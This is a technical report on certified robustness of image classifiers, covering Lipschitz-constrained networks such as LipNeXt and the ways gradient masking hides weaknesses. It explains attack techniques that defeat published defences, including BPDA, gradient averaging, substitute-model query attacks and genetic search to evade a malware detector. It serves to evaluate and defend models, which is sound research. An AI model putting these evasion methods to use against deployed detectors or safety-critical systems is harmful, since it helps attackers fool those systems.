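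### Layers that meet the limit by construction

Another approach is to let the optimizer adjust a matrix θ freely and to compute the layer's actual weights from θ with a formula that always gives a constant of at most 1. The Cayley transform is one such formula:

A = θ − θᵀ, W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

For example, if θ is the 2-by-2 matrix with rows (0.3, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.1), subtracting its transpose gives A, with rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0). The formula then gives W, with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). W is a rotation that sends the vector (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), which also has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Any other θ also gives an orthogonal W, so training can't break the constraint.

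Training takes more computation because each step must compute the formula, including the matrix inverse, and pass gradients back through it. After training, the developer can compute W once and store it, so a dense layer (one that multiplies by a full matrix) runs as fast as an ordinary dense layer.

Convolutional layers, which slide a small filter across an image, are harder to make orthogonal. The Cayley method applies a Fourier transform, which turns a convolution into a separate matrix multiplication for each frequency, and then makes each of those matrices orthogonal. The transform and its inverse remain part of every forward pass, even after training.

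There are several alternatives to Cayley. BRO builds a reflection from θ. AOL divides the weights by factors large enough to keep the Lipschitz constant at most 1. SLL combines the weights and the activation into one layer that adds a correction to its input. SOC uses the matrix exponential of A, which is exactly orthogonal, but approximates it with the first few terms of an infinite series. It computes those terms for every input, so inference takes more compute as the number of terms grows.

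### Updates that stay orthogonal

The optimizer itself can also enforce the constraint. It starts with orthogonal weights and makes each update a small rotation:

W ← W · exp(Δ)

The direction of the rotation, Δ, comes from the gradient of the loss. It satisfies Δᵀ = −Δ, which makes exp(Δ) orthogonal, so multiplying an orthogonal weight matrix by exp(Δ) keeps it orthogonal. The layer therefore needs neither a formula in the forward pass nor a penalty in the training loss to enforce orthogonality.

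Calculating exp(Δ) exactly is slow for large matrices. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, exploit the fact that large networks train with small steps, for which a short series is very accurate. For the smallest steps they use

exp(Δ) ≈ I + Δ + ½Δ²

and for larger ones they add more terms. Take Δ with rows (0, −0.03) and (0.03, 0). With the squared term, the update stretches vectors by about one part in ten million. If 10,000 such updates all rotated the same way, the total stretch would be about 0.1%. Without the squared term, the same updates would stretch vectors by a factor of about 90.

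Hu and colleagues replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the data to stop small errors from accumulating. This correction is slow, but it runs only once per pass. Without it, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

The table shows which methods give an exact bound, ignoring floating-point rounding errors. It includes spectral normalization, an older method that divides each weight matrix by an estimate of its largest singular value.

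| Method | Limit on each layer's constant |
|---|---|
| Parseval penalty | Approaches 1, but may exceed it |
| Spectral normalization | Approaches 1 from above, because the usual estimate is too low until it converges |
| Cayley, BRO | Exactly 1, with orthogonal weights |
| AOL, SLL | Never above 1; the layers become nearly orthogonal during training |
| SOC | Approaches 1 as the series gets longer |
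| LipNeXt | 1 after each correction, with tiny errors in between |

### Activations that keep the signal's length

ReLU satisfies the constraint but discards information. It maps both −1 and −3 to zero, so a difference of 2 disappears. An ordinary network can compensate with larger weights in the next layer, but a 1-Lipschitz network cannot.

Limiting each layer of a ReLU network to a Lipschitz constant of 1 can reduce the slope of its output, for example when it computes the absolute value |x|. Without the limit, a network can copy x into the pair (x, −x), apply ReLU to both and add the results. The copying and the addition each have a Lipschitz constant of √2, so the constrained network has to divide each by √2. Its output is then |x|/2, which has half the slope and therefore half the margin. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that ReLU networks whose weights obey such limits cannot represent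 |x| at its full slope.

MinMax avoids this loss because it only reorders values, putting the larger of each pair first. For example, it turns the scaled pair (x, −x)/√2 into (|x|, −|x|)/√2. Subtracting the second value from the first and dividing by √2 again gives exactly |x|. GroupSort does the same with larger groups, sorting the values in each.

The proof that GroupSort networks can approximate any Lipschitz function does not carry over directly to the ℓ2 norm. ReLU can also work in networks that add each layer's result to its input, as SLL does. In practice, the choice among activations that preserve length matters little. Replacing MinMax in LipNeXt with an activation that takes the absolute value of three-quarters of the features and leaves the rest unchanged raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 84.4% to 85.0%.

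### How the loss balances accuracy and margin

A 1-Lipschitz network can have a perfectly valid certificate of almost zero for every image. To be useful, it also needs large margins, and these depend on the training loss. A common choice is

loss = −τ · ln p_y, where p = softmax( (F(x) − ξ·e_y) / τ )

The softmax function turns scores into probabilities, and p_y is the probability of the true class. The offset ξ is subtracted only from the true class's score, which the vector e_y selects. The temperature τ determines how large a margin must be before increasing it further barely reduces the loss.

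Two classes with ξ = 0 are enough to show the temperature's effect. The table gives how fast the loss falls as each image's margin grows, which measures how strongly training pushes to widen that margin.

| Image | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with a margin of 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Wrong, with a margin of −0.10 | 0.52 | 0.73 |

With τ = 1, the two images count almost equally, so training keeps widening margins that are already positive. With τ = 0.1, the misclassified image counts about 40 times as much, and training concentrates on correcting mistakes. Chiron and colleagues credit Béthune and colleagues (2022) with using the temperature to control this balance.

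The offset works more directly. Brau and colleagues give √2 · L · ε as a typical value, which is 0.40 for L = 1 and a radius ε of 72/255. With this offset, the loss treats a margin of 0.40 as a tie.

A related method, GloRo, adds an extra class that scores highest whenever the margin is too small to certify the required radius. During training, the network learns to avoid predicting this class. In use, that prediction can serve as an abstention, which would suit the radiology reader.

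Dividing the scores by τ has the same effect as multiplying the network's constant by 1/τ, so Chiron and colleagues varied L instead. Their ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 show how wide the range of outcomes is:

| L | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at ℓ2 36/255 | Accuracy under AutoAttack at ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% | 51.8% |
| 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% | 46.1% |
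| 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% | 41.9% |
| 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% | 32.8% |

The network with L = 1 is worse than the one with L = 4 in every column, so the strictest setting is not the safest. At L = 128, the certificates are almost useless, although AutoAttack still fails on a third of the images at more than three times the distance.

Chiron and colleagues' method, LiST, adjusts L until the network's average confidence matches its accuracy on held-out images. This would help a team using the abstention rule described earlier, which needs a realistic estimate of the chance of error on ordinary inputs. The L = 1 network was underconfident by 23 percentage points, while LiST's average confidence error was 0.8 points. On CIFAR-10, LiST produced a constant of about 35 and a clean accuracy of about 87%. Its certified accuracy is less clear, because the paper reports 34.5% in one table and 25.8% in another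 for what appears to be the same setting.

### Why standard attention has no Lipschitz constant

Transformers, the network design behind most current language models and many vision models, split their input into pieces called tokens. Their central operation, attention, replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens. The weights depend on products of tokens, so the input affects both the weights and the values being averaged.

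Take three tokens that are single numbers, x₁ = 0, x₂ = c and x₃ = −c, and ignore the learned weights. The new value of the first token is an average in which token j has a weight proportional to e raised to the power x₁ · xⱼ. While x₁ is zero, all three weights are equal and the average is zero. Now raise x₁ to 0.01:

| c | New value of the first token | Change in output per unit of change in input |
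|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 67 |
| 100 | 57.5 | 5,750 |

As c grows, the ratio grows without limit, so no single Lipschitz constant holds for every input. Limiting the size of the tokens would give a finite constant, but it could be very large. Layer normalization, another standard part of transformers, has a similar problem when the values it rescales are almost equal.

One substitute for dot-product attention computes the attention weights from the distances between tokens, but its Lipschitz bound gets worse as the input gets longer. LipsFormer replaces every component of the transformer that lacks a Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with robustness certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

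In one language-model experiment, enforcing a small Lipschitz bound greatly reduced accuracy. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained transformers with 145 million weights and a modified form of attention to predict the next token of internet text. With a bound below 10, accuracy was 21.2%, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary transformer. They could match 39.4% only with a bound of 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to certify anything useful. In practice, that network stayed far from the worst case its bound allows. On one large batch of text, its largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 for the ordinary transformer.

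### LipNeXt and its predecessors

Until 2026, most 1-Lipschitz image classifiers were small convolutional networks, and making them larger soon stopped helping. LipNeXt, from January 2026, has up to two billion weights and uses neither attention nor convolutions.

Each LipNeXt layer combines information from different parts of an image by shifting some of the features by one position. One-sixteenth of all features move in each of four directions, and the rest stay in place. Orthogonal matrices mix the features before and after the shift, so different combinations move in each layer. Features that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge, so the shift only rearranges values and preserves the length of the vector they form.

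Hu and colleagues prove that if a filter acts on one feature at a time and preserves length exactly, it can have only one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which makes it a shift. Without any shifts, the network could not combine information across the image, and its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

The next table compares LipNeXt with two earlier networks, LiResNet (2023) and BRONet (2025), which uses the BRO formula. All figures come from Hu and colleagues, who took some of the earlier results from the BRONet paper. The radii are in the ℓ2 norm.

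| CIFAR-10 network | Weights | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 83 million | No | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
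| LipNeXt | 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Training on generated images accounts for much of the progress. It raised BRONet's certified accuracy at 72/255 by 10.2 points. The largest LipNeXt, trained with the same kind of data, has 7.5 times as many weights as BRONet. It is 5.5 points more accurate on clean images, but its certified accuracy at 72/255 is only 1.2 points higher, which is not much more than the sampling error of about 0.9 points for 10,000 test images.

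The fairest test of the design itself compares the smallest LipNeXt with BRONet, both trained without generated images. They are similar in size and clean accuracy, but LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 3.4 points higher at radius 108/255. Without generated images, making LipNeXt four times larger raised its clean accuracy but lowered its certified accuracy at that radius, another case of robust overfitting. AOL certified 49.0% of images at the same radius, more than any of these networks trained without generated images, but its clean accuracy was only 71.6%.

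On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate LipNeXt networks for radii of 36/255 and 1. Each cell lists clean accuracy, then certified accuracy. Times are in minutes per pass through the training data on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 processors.

| ImageNet network | Weights | Generated images | Minutes per pass | For radius 36/255 | For radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 5.3 | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
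| BRONet | 86 million | No | 10.5 | 49.3% / 37.6% | not reported |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | not reported | 52.3% / 40.7% | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 8.9 | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 17.8 | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

The two results in the last row come from different networks, so a buyer cannot get both in one model. The network that certifies 22.4% of images at a radius of 1 classifies only 41.0% of clean images correctly, not 57.0%.

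LipNeXt's advantage over BRONet is also small given the difference in model size. When trained with generated images, BRONet reaches 40.7% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. That is half a point less than a LipNeXt that has 23 times as many weights and was trained without generated images. At a radius of 1, LipNeXt's gain over LiResNet is larger, at 8.2 points, but LiResNet is about a fortieth of its size.

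LipNeXt trains quickly for its size. The billion-weight version takes less time per pass than BRONet, because BRONet's Fourier transforms require slower, higher-precision arithmetic. A hundred passes with the two-billion-weight version would take about 30 hours.

In experiments on 400 ImageNet classes, certified accuracy at a radius of 1 kept rising with network width, from 22.9% to 30.0% as the width quadrupled. Extra depth stopped helping after 64 layers.

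As of October 2026, no later Lipschitz-constrained network appears to have higher certified accuracy on these benchmarks. Other work that year made the methods easier to use or applied them to new tasks. *Orthogonium* (2026), for example, provides tested versions of many 1-Lipschitz layers in one software library.

### What a developer gives up

The extra training time depends on the method. *LipSSD* (2026) describes a 1-Lipschitz object detector that took about twice as long to train as the ordinary version, compared with roughly nine times as long for TRADES. But a network has to satisfy the constraint throughout, so a team normally has to train it from scratch rather than adapt a good pre-trained one.

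Once the network is deployed, the certificate requires almost no computation beyond the forward pass. If a pass takes 5 ms, the vehicle camera could certify every frame and have 10 ms of its 15 ms budget left. The 5 ms figure is for a modest network, and one with two billion weights might not run in 15 ms on a car's hardware.

Lipschitz constraints reduce clean accuracy moderately on CIFAR-10 and severely on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 network with 92.7% clean accuracy is 6.8 points below the best ordinary network. On ImageNet, the best LipNeXt has 57.0% clean accuracy, while the ordinary networks in Bunzel's comparison average about 82%. An error rate of 43% on unaltered images would be unacceptable for most uses, even with certified robustness.

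Certified accuracy also depends on the amount of training data. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set raises it by about 5%. A hospital with a few thousand labelled X-rays should expect much weaker results than those reported on a benchmark with 50,000 images.

The certified changes are also small. A change with an ℓ2 norm of 36/255 could move one pixel value by 36 on the 0–255 scale, or 324 values by 2 each. *LipSSD* also notes that nobody has yet used Lipschitz constraints to certify an object detector, so a proof for the vehicle camera would cover only the step that classifies a sign, not the step that finds it.

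### Networks built for the ℓ∞ norm

As with smoothing, an ℓ2 certificate shrinks when a developer converts it to the ℓ∞ norm. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 108/255 becomes an ℓ∞ radius of just under 2/255.

*Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) deals with this by changing the basic unit of the network. An ordinary unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. The new unit finds the largest difference between any input and its weight, then adds a constant b:

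u(x) = max |xᵢ − wᵢ| + b

If the inputs are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 and the weights are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.1, the absolute differences are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4, so the unit outputs the largest, 0.4, plus its bias b. An attacker who changes each input by at most ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, changes each difference by at most ε, so the largest difference also changes by at most ε. The same limit then applies to the next layer's inputs, so no class score can change by more than ε, however deep the network is.

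In a network that is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm, a perturbation of size ε can lower the highest score by at most ε and raise another by at most ε, so a margin of M between the top two scores certifies an ℓ∞ radius of M/2. A radius of 8/255 requires a margin above 0.063. A network that is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm would need a margin of about 2.5, some 39 times as large, to certify the same ℓ∞ radius on a CIFAR-10 image. The certificate again takes one forward pass, whatever the network's size.

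ℓ∞-distance networks are difficult to train. Each unit's output depends only on the input that differs most from its corresponding weight, so a small change to any other weight usually has no effect, and the gradient carries little information. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) identifies this as a major obstacle, even though a large enough network can approximate any function that is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm on a bounded set of inputs. SortNet, from *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022), generalizes the design by sorting these differences by size and taking a weighted sum of them. The ℓ∞-distance network is the special case that puts all the weight on the largest difference.

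Conversion from ℓ2 still competes with specialized networks. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), converted certificates from Gaussian smoothing can reach state-of-the-art certified ℓ∞ robustness. But on large images these certificates cover only tiny changes to each pixel, so a developer who needs proof against small changes to every pixel of a photograph or an X-ray has few good options.

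## How gradient masking hides weaknesses and why it fails

Gradient masking makes a model's gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples, so a masked model can do well against PGD and still be easy to fool.

Some defences mask gradients because of how they are built. A model that rounds its input or alters it at random does this, even if the designer only meant to remove the attacker's changes. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call this kind of masking obfuscated gradients. Masking can also arise during training, when a network learns weights that happen to misdirect the attack, and the developer may never notice.

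### Why hiding the gradient leaves the errors in place

Take a two-class model that gives an image a score of 2.0 for the true class, A, and 0.5 for class B. The gap between the scores is 1.5, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18. The attacker follows the gradient of the loss, which is

∇L = −p_B · ∇(score of A − score of B)

where p_B is the probability of class B. Now an engineer multiplies every score by 100:

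| | Scores for A and B | Gap | p_B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.0 and 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.18 | A |
| Scores multiplied by 100 | 200 and 50 | 150 | 7 × 10⁻⁶⁶, stored as 0 | A |
| The same, divided by 100 in the attack | 2.0 and 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.18 | A |

Neural networks commonly use 32-bit arithmetic, which rounds positive numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵ to zero. The second model's p_B is far below that limit, so the whole gradient becomes zero. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a tiny gradient would work as well as a large one, but a zero gradient gives no direction and leaves the image unchanged. An attacker with a copy of the model can restore the gradient by dividing the scores by 100 before the softmax.

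The example shows why masking fails as a defence:

1. The label depends only on which score is highest. Multiplying all the scores by 100 does not change their order, so every possible input keeps its label.
2. The decision boundary, where the two scores tie, has therefore not moved.
3. Every adversarial example remains, at the same distance from the original image.
4. The multiplication blocks only one way of finding those examples, which is to follow the gradient of this model's loss.
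5. An attacker can use any other way, and needs only one that works.

Most real defences that mask gradients also move the decision boundary a little, so they may add some robustness. When they do, their accuracy under PGD reflects both that gain and the attack's failure to find adversarial examples that still exist. A tester can separate the two only with an attack that gets around the masking.

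### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation had much the same effect as the multiplication by 100, although its inventors were trying to make the network less sensitive to its input. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed four steps:

1. Train a network while dividing its scores by a temperature T, such as 100, before the softmax.
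2. Use this network to label the training images with probabilities instead of single classes. A badly written 7 might get 60% for 7 and 40% for 1.
3. Train a second network of the same design on those probabilities, again dividing its scores by T.
4. Put the second network into use without the division.

The inventors of defensive distillation tested it with an attack that completely changes a limited number of pixels, up to 112 of the 784 in a handwritten digit, to obtain a chosen false label. At temperature T = 100, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, while clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 points. In some cases the gradients shrank by a factor of 10³⁰, which they took as a sign of lower sensitivity. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that the defence also stopped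 FGSM.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found a simpler explanation for the small gradients. In step 3, the network learns scores about T times larger to compensate for the division. Step 4 removes the division but leaves the large scores. In their experiment, the sizes of a network's ten scores added up to 5.8 on average without distillation and 482 with it.

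Carlini and Wagner then repaired the attack by dividing the scores by T and making two other small changes. It succeeded on 96.4% of attempts against a distilled MNIST network, changing about 36 pixels on average, and on 86% against an ordinary network, changing 45 pixels. They caution that this comparison is not entirely fair, because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), introduced attacks that lower the gap between the scores without using the softmax. The attacks succeeded every time against distilled networks on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. In the original tests, raising the temperature over that range had cut the older attack's success rate from 91% to about 0.5%. With the new ℓ2 attack, the average distance to an adversarial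 example barely correlated with temperature (−0.05).

The paper concludes that distillation adds almost no value. That is slightly too harsh given its own CIFAR-10 figures, where distillation raised the average ℓ2 change needed to produce a randomly chosen false label from 0.33 to 0.60. Distillation may have moved the decision boundary somewhat, but far less than the original results implied.

Rounding to zero only partly explains why FGSM fails on distilled networks. The attack still failed after Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by T, and they could not say why. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* suggests that distillation also flattens the loss close to the training images. In its experiments, FGSM failed when computed on the distilled network but succeeded at every temperature when computed on an undistilled substitute. Some of the inventors of the defence later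 modified it to reduce the masking, according to *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022).

### Masking that arises unnoticed

Single-step adversarial training can also produce masking, and the catastrophic overfitting described earlier is an abrupt form of it. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (Vivek and Babu, 2020) calls the apparent gain "pseudo robustness".

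Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found such masking in an Inception v3 network that Kurakin and others had adversarially trained on ImageNet with a single-step attack. Its gradients were longer on average than those of an ordinary Inception v3 (0.17 compared with 0.10), but they pointed in less useful directions. Tramèr and colleagues compared the changes that single-step and multi-step attacks make, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The average similarity was 0.13 for the ordinary network and 0.02 for the adversarially trained one.

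They then attacked both networks in two ways, with changes of up to 16/256 per pixel. The table gives the share of 10,000 test images that each network misclassified:

| Network under attack | Attack computed on the network itself | Attack computed on another, undefended network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Inception v3 | 69.6% | 43.8% |
| Inception v3 with single-step adversarial training | 26.6% | 36.3% |

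An attacker who knows a network's weights should do better than one who doesn't, and this was true for the ordinary network. The reverse was true for the adversarially trained network, because its own gradients were less useful for attacking it than another network's. Adversarial training still gave some real protection, reducing errors under the transferred attack from 43.8% to 36.3%. But a developer who tested the network only with attacks based on its own gradients would have greatly overestimated that protection.

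### Three kinds of obfuscated gradients and the answer to each

Athalye and colleagues sort the defences that mask gradients by design into three kinds, according to what goes wrong with the gradient. For each kind, there is a general technique for attacking it.

A defence has **shattered gradients** when its gradients are missing or wrong, usually because it includes a step with no useful slope. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000, so the slope between them is zero.

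Attackers can get around this with BPDA, which uses a differentiable stand-in for that step in the backward pass. If the step leaves the image nearly unchanged, the simplest stand-in is a function that returns its input. Suppose a model rounds pixel values to the nearest tenth, so that 0.52 becomes 0.5, and a higher value would raise the loss. The true gradient is zero, so PGD leaves the value at 0.52. With the stand-in, the attacker moves it to 0.54 and then to 0.56, which the model rounds to 0.6.

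These gradients are approximate, so the attack may need more steps. The forward pass has to use the real operation. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in for both passes, the attack became much weaker or failed completely.

**Stochastic gradients** come from defences that make new random changes for each decision, such as resizing the image or switching off parts of the network. A gradient from one run is for a version of the model that the attacker will probably never face again. The attacker can overcome this by averaging the gradient over many runs, as in the expectation-over-transformation method for physical attacks.

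Averaging slopes over many runs can make an attack much more effective. For example, suppose the average slope for each pixel value is 0.1, and the randomness in one run adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A single run gives the right sign for about 54% of the values and the wrong sign for 46%, so if all the values matter equally, the attacker gets only 8% of the full effect. Averaging 100 runs reduces the standard deviation of the error to 0.1, which raises the share of correct signs to 84% and gives the attacker 68% of the full effect.

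**Vanishing and exploding gradients** arise when a defence processes the image through many repeated steps before classifying it. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of all the steps, so the resulting gradient can be too small or too large to be much use to an attacker. With 100 steps, the product is about 10⁻³⁰ if each slope is 0.5, and about 4 × 10¹⁷ if each slope is 1.5.

Suppose a defence replaces each image with the closest one that an image generator, G, can produce, and needs hundreds of steps to find it. The attacker can get around this with a change of variables, writing the altered image as G(z) and searching over z, the generator's input. G can already produce every image in this search, so the defence would leave them unchanged if it worked perfectly. The attacker can therefore ignore those steps and compute a gradient through G just once.

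### Nine defences from one conference

To find out how common these problems were, Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six of those seven completely and one partly, under each paper's original threat model.

| Defence | Data | Kind of masking | Accuracy under attack in the original tests | Accuracy under the new attacks |
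|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations, such as JPEG compression | ImageNet | Shattered, and in some versions stochastic | Over 60% for the best versions | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality, a detector | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | Not comparable | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | Stochastic | Not given | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
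| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Vanishing or exploding | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | Vanishing or exploding | 70% to over 95% | 55% |

The table does not rank the defences, because radii and test conditions differ from row to row. The detector's inventors told Athalye and colleagues that they had not meant it as a defence. Defense-GAN is the only defence that the attacks broke just partly. It cleans images with a generator, much as in the example above, but imperfectly, and its errors also disturbed the attacker's carefully chosen images. Athalye and colleagues had to attack through a differentiable stand-in instead, which succeeded 45% of the time. The remaining 55% is weak evidence of robustness, because a better attack could lower it.

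The remaining two defences used adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues could not push the robustness of either below what had been claimed. They measured 47% accuracy under attack for Mądry and colleagues' method at the usual CIFAR-10 radius.

Combining gradient masking with adversarial training can also make the training less effective. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had a claimed accuracy of 80%, but the new attack reduced it to 30%, below the 47% for adversarial training alone. The encoding had weakened the attack used in training, so the network never learned to withstand a strong one.

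These nine papers, all from one conference, show that competent researchers and reviewers can miss gradient masking, even when the researchers have tried to attack their own defences. They are not enough to establish what share of all defences relies on masking.

### Attacks that avoid the model's gradients

An attacker can also leave the masked model's gradients alone and use those of a substitute. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* gives a method that needs only the target's labels:

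1. Collect about 100 inputs of the right type and ask the target to label them.
2. Train a substitute on the answers.
3. Use the substitute's gradients to create a new variant of each input, in a direction where the substitute's answer changes quickly, and ask the target to label the variants.
4. Retrain the substitute on the enlarged set, and repeat.
5. Compute adversarial examples on the substitute and submit them to the target.

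Each round doubles the set, so three rounds expand 100 inputs to 800. With 800 queries, the attack caused misclassification rates of 96.19% on a digit classifier hosted by Amazon and 88.94% on one hosted by Google. It changed pixel values by up to 0.3, nearly ten times the usual 8/255, so these rates are weak evidence of how well it works with smaller changes.

The attack requires usable gradients from the substitute but not from the target. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) extends it to other kinds of model, including decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no tests and have no gradient.

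A second experiment in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* used substitutes to separate masking from real robustness. It trained digit classifiers on FGSM examples with two different radii, then attacked both with changes of up to 0.3:

| Radius used in training | Success of FGSM computed on the target | Success of FGSM computed on a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
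| 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |

Training with the smaller radius mostly hid the errors from attacks that used the target's own gradients. Training with the larger radius stopped both attacks, though both were single-step and a multi-step attack might have done better.

Adversarial examples transfer more reliably if the attacker pushes them well past the substitute's decision boundary. Carlini and Wagner transferred examples from an ordinary MNIST network to a distilled one. Nearly all of them fooled the distilled network once the wrong class outscored every other class by about 40 on the ordinary network. A margin of about 20 was enough when the target was undistilled, so distillation made transfer harder but did not prevent it.

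Other attacks use no gradients. If the model returns confidence scores, an attacker can make a random change to the input, keep it if the true class's score falls, and try again. If the model returns only labels, the attacker can start from an image it gets wrong and move that image gradually towards the original, keeping only the steps that preserve the error. These searches take more queries than gradient-based attacks, but a flat or noisy gradient does not stop them.

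Malware authors could use a similar search. Xu and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters files and keeps the most promising variants. In six days, it found 500 variants that evaded a malware detector. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* describes this method as too slow and as needing too many queries for a remote target. Those limits would not protect the malware detector in this report's example, because the criminals there own a copy and can query it as often as they like.

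### A recent case: "Ensemble everything everywhere"

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's "Ensemble everything everywhere" shows that masking can still mislead experienced researchers and standard tests. It appeared to offer high robustness in a single forward pass, with no adversarial training. The defence has three parts:

- It makes several copies of the image at different resolutions, adds random noise and other random changes, and feeds them to the network together.
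- It takes class scores from several layers inside the network, not only from the last one.
- It combines those scores with a rule called CrossMax. The rule first subtracts each layer's highest score from that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score across the layers. The final score for a class is the third-highest of the values left for it.

The random changes make the gradients stochastic. CrossMax can also make them change abruptly, because a small change in the image can alter which layer supplies the third-highest value.

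Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its published code and attacked it with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. The fourth, fifth and sixth rows of the table each add something to the attack in the row above:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
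| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed on a copy that averages the scores instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Better of this attack and a second one | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Existing techniques therefore reduced robust accuracy from about 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. The largest drop on CIFAR-10 came from using a copy of the model without CrossMax as the substitute (fourth row).

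Zhang and colleagues used only 100 test images from each set, so the true CIFAR-10 figure could plausibly be from about 6% to 19%, still far below 62%. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had also reported higher robustness for larger networks, some with adversarial training added. Zhang and colleagues could not test those networks because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released them.

The new attacks show that a network can have gradients that look meaningful and still have very little robustness. Such gradients were part of the case for the defence. When an attacker altered a blank image until the network classified it as a cat, the result had cat-like features. Many robust networks behave this way, which seemed to suggest that the defence's gradients were sound.

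The first version of the attack paper reported even lower accuracy because a bug let the attack make changes up to ten times larger than the limit. Fort found the bug, and the figures here come from the corrected second version. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program.

### The case for masking, and the replies

Masking does stop some attackers. Many would-be attackers will download a standard tool, run it once and give up if it fails. An attacker who cannot obtain the weights may also be limited to a few queries, because the service charges for them or blocks heavy users. Tramèr and colleagues call black-box security a reasonable and more tractable goal for deployed models, though white-box security is stronger. On this view, a developer who cannot stop every attacker might still use masking to stop the weaker ones.

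How much this helps depends on how long the obstacle lasts. A limit of 100 queries a day would stretch an 800-query attack to eight days, but an attacker with eight accounts could finish in one day. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* notes that a group of colluding users is hard to detect. An attacker with a good public substitute may need no queries until the final attempt. Once one skilled person publishes a working attack, others can download it.

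Athalye and colleagues do not count a defence as more robust just because an attack on it takes more computing time, such as ten seconds instead of one. This is the right standard for a safety case, since a saboteur who spends a month on one traffic sign loses little by spending another week. Tramèr and colleagues pursued black-box security by training their networks on adversarial examples transferred from other models, rather than by relying on gradient masking.

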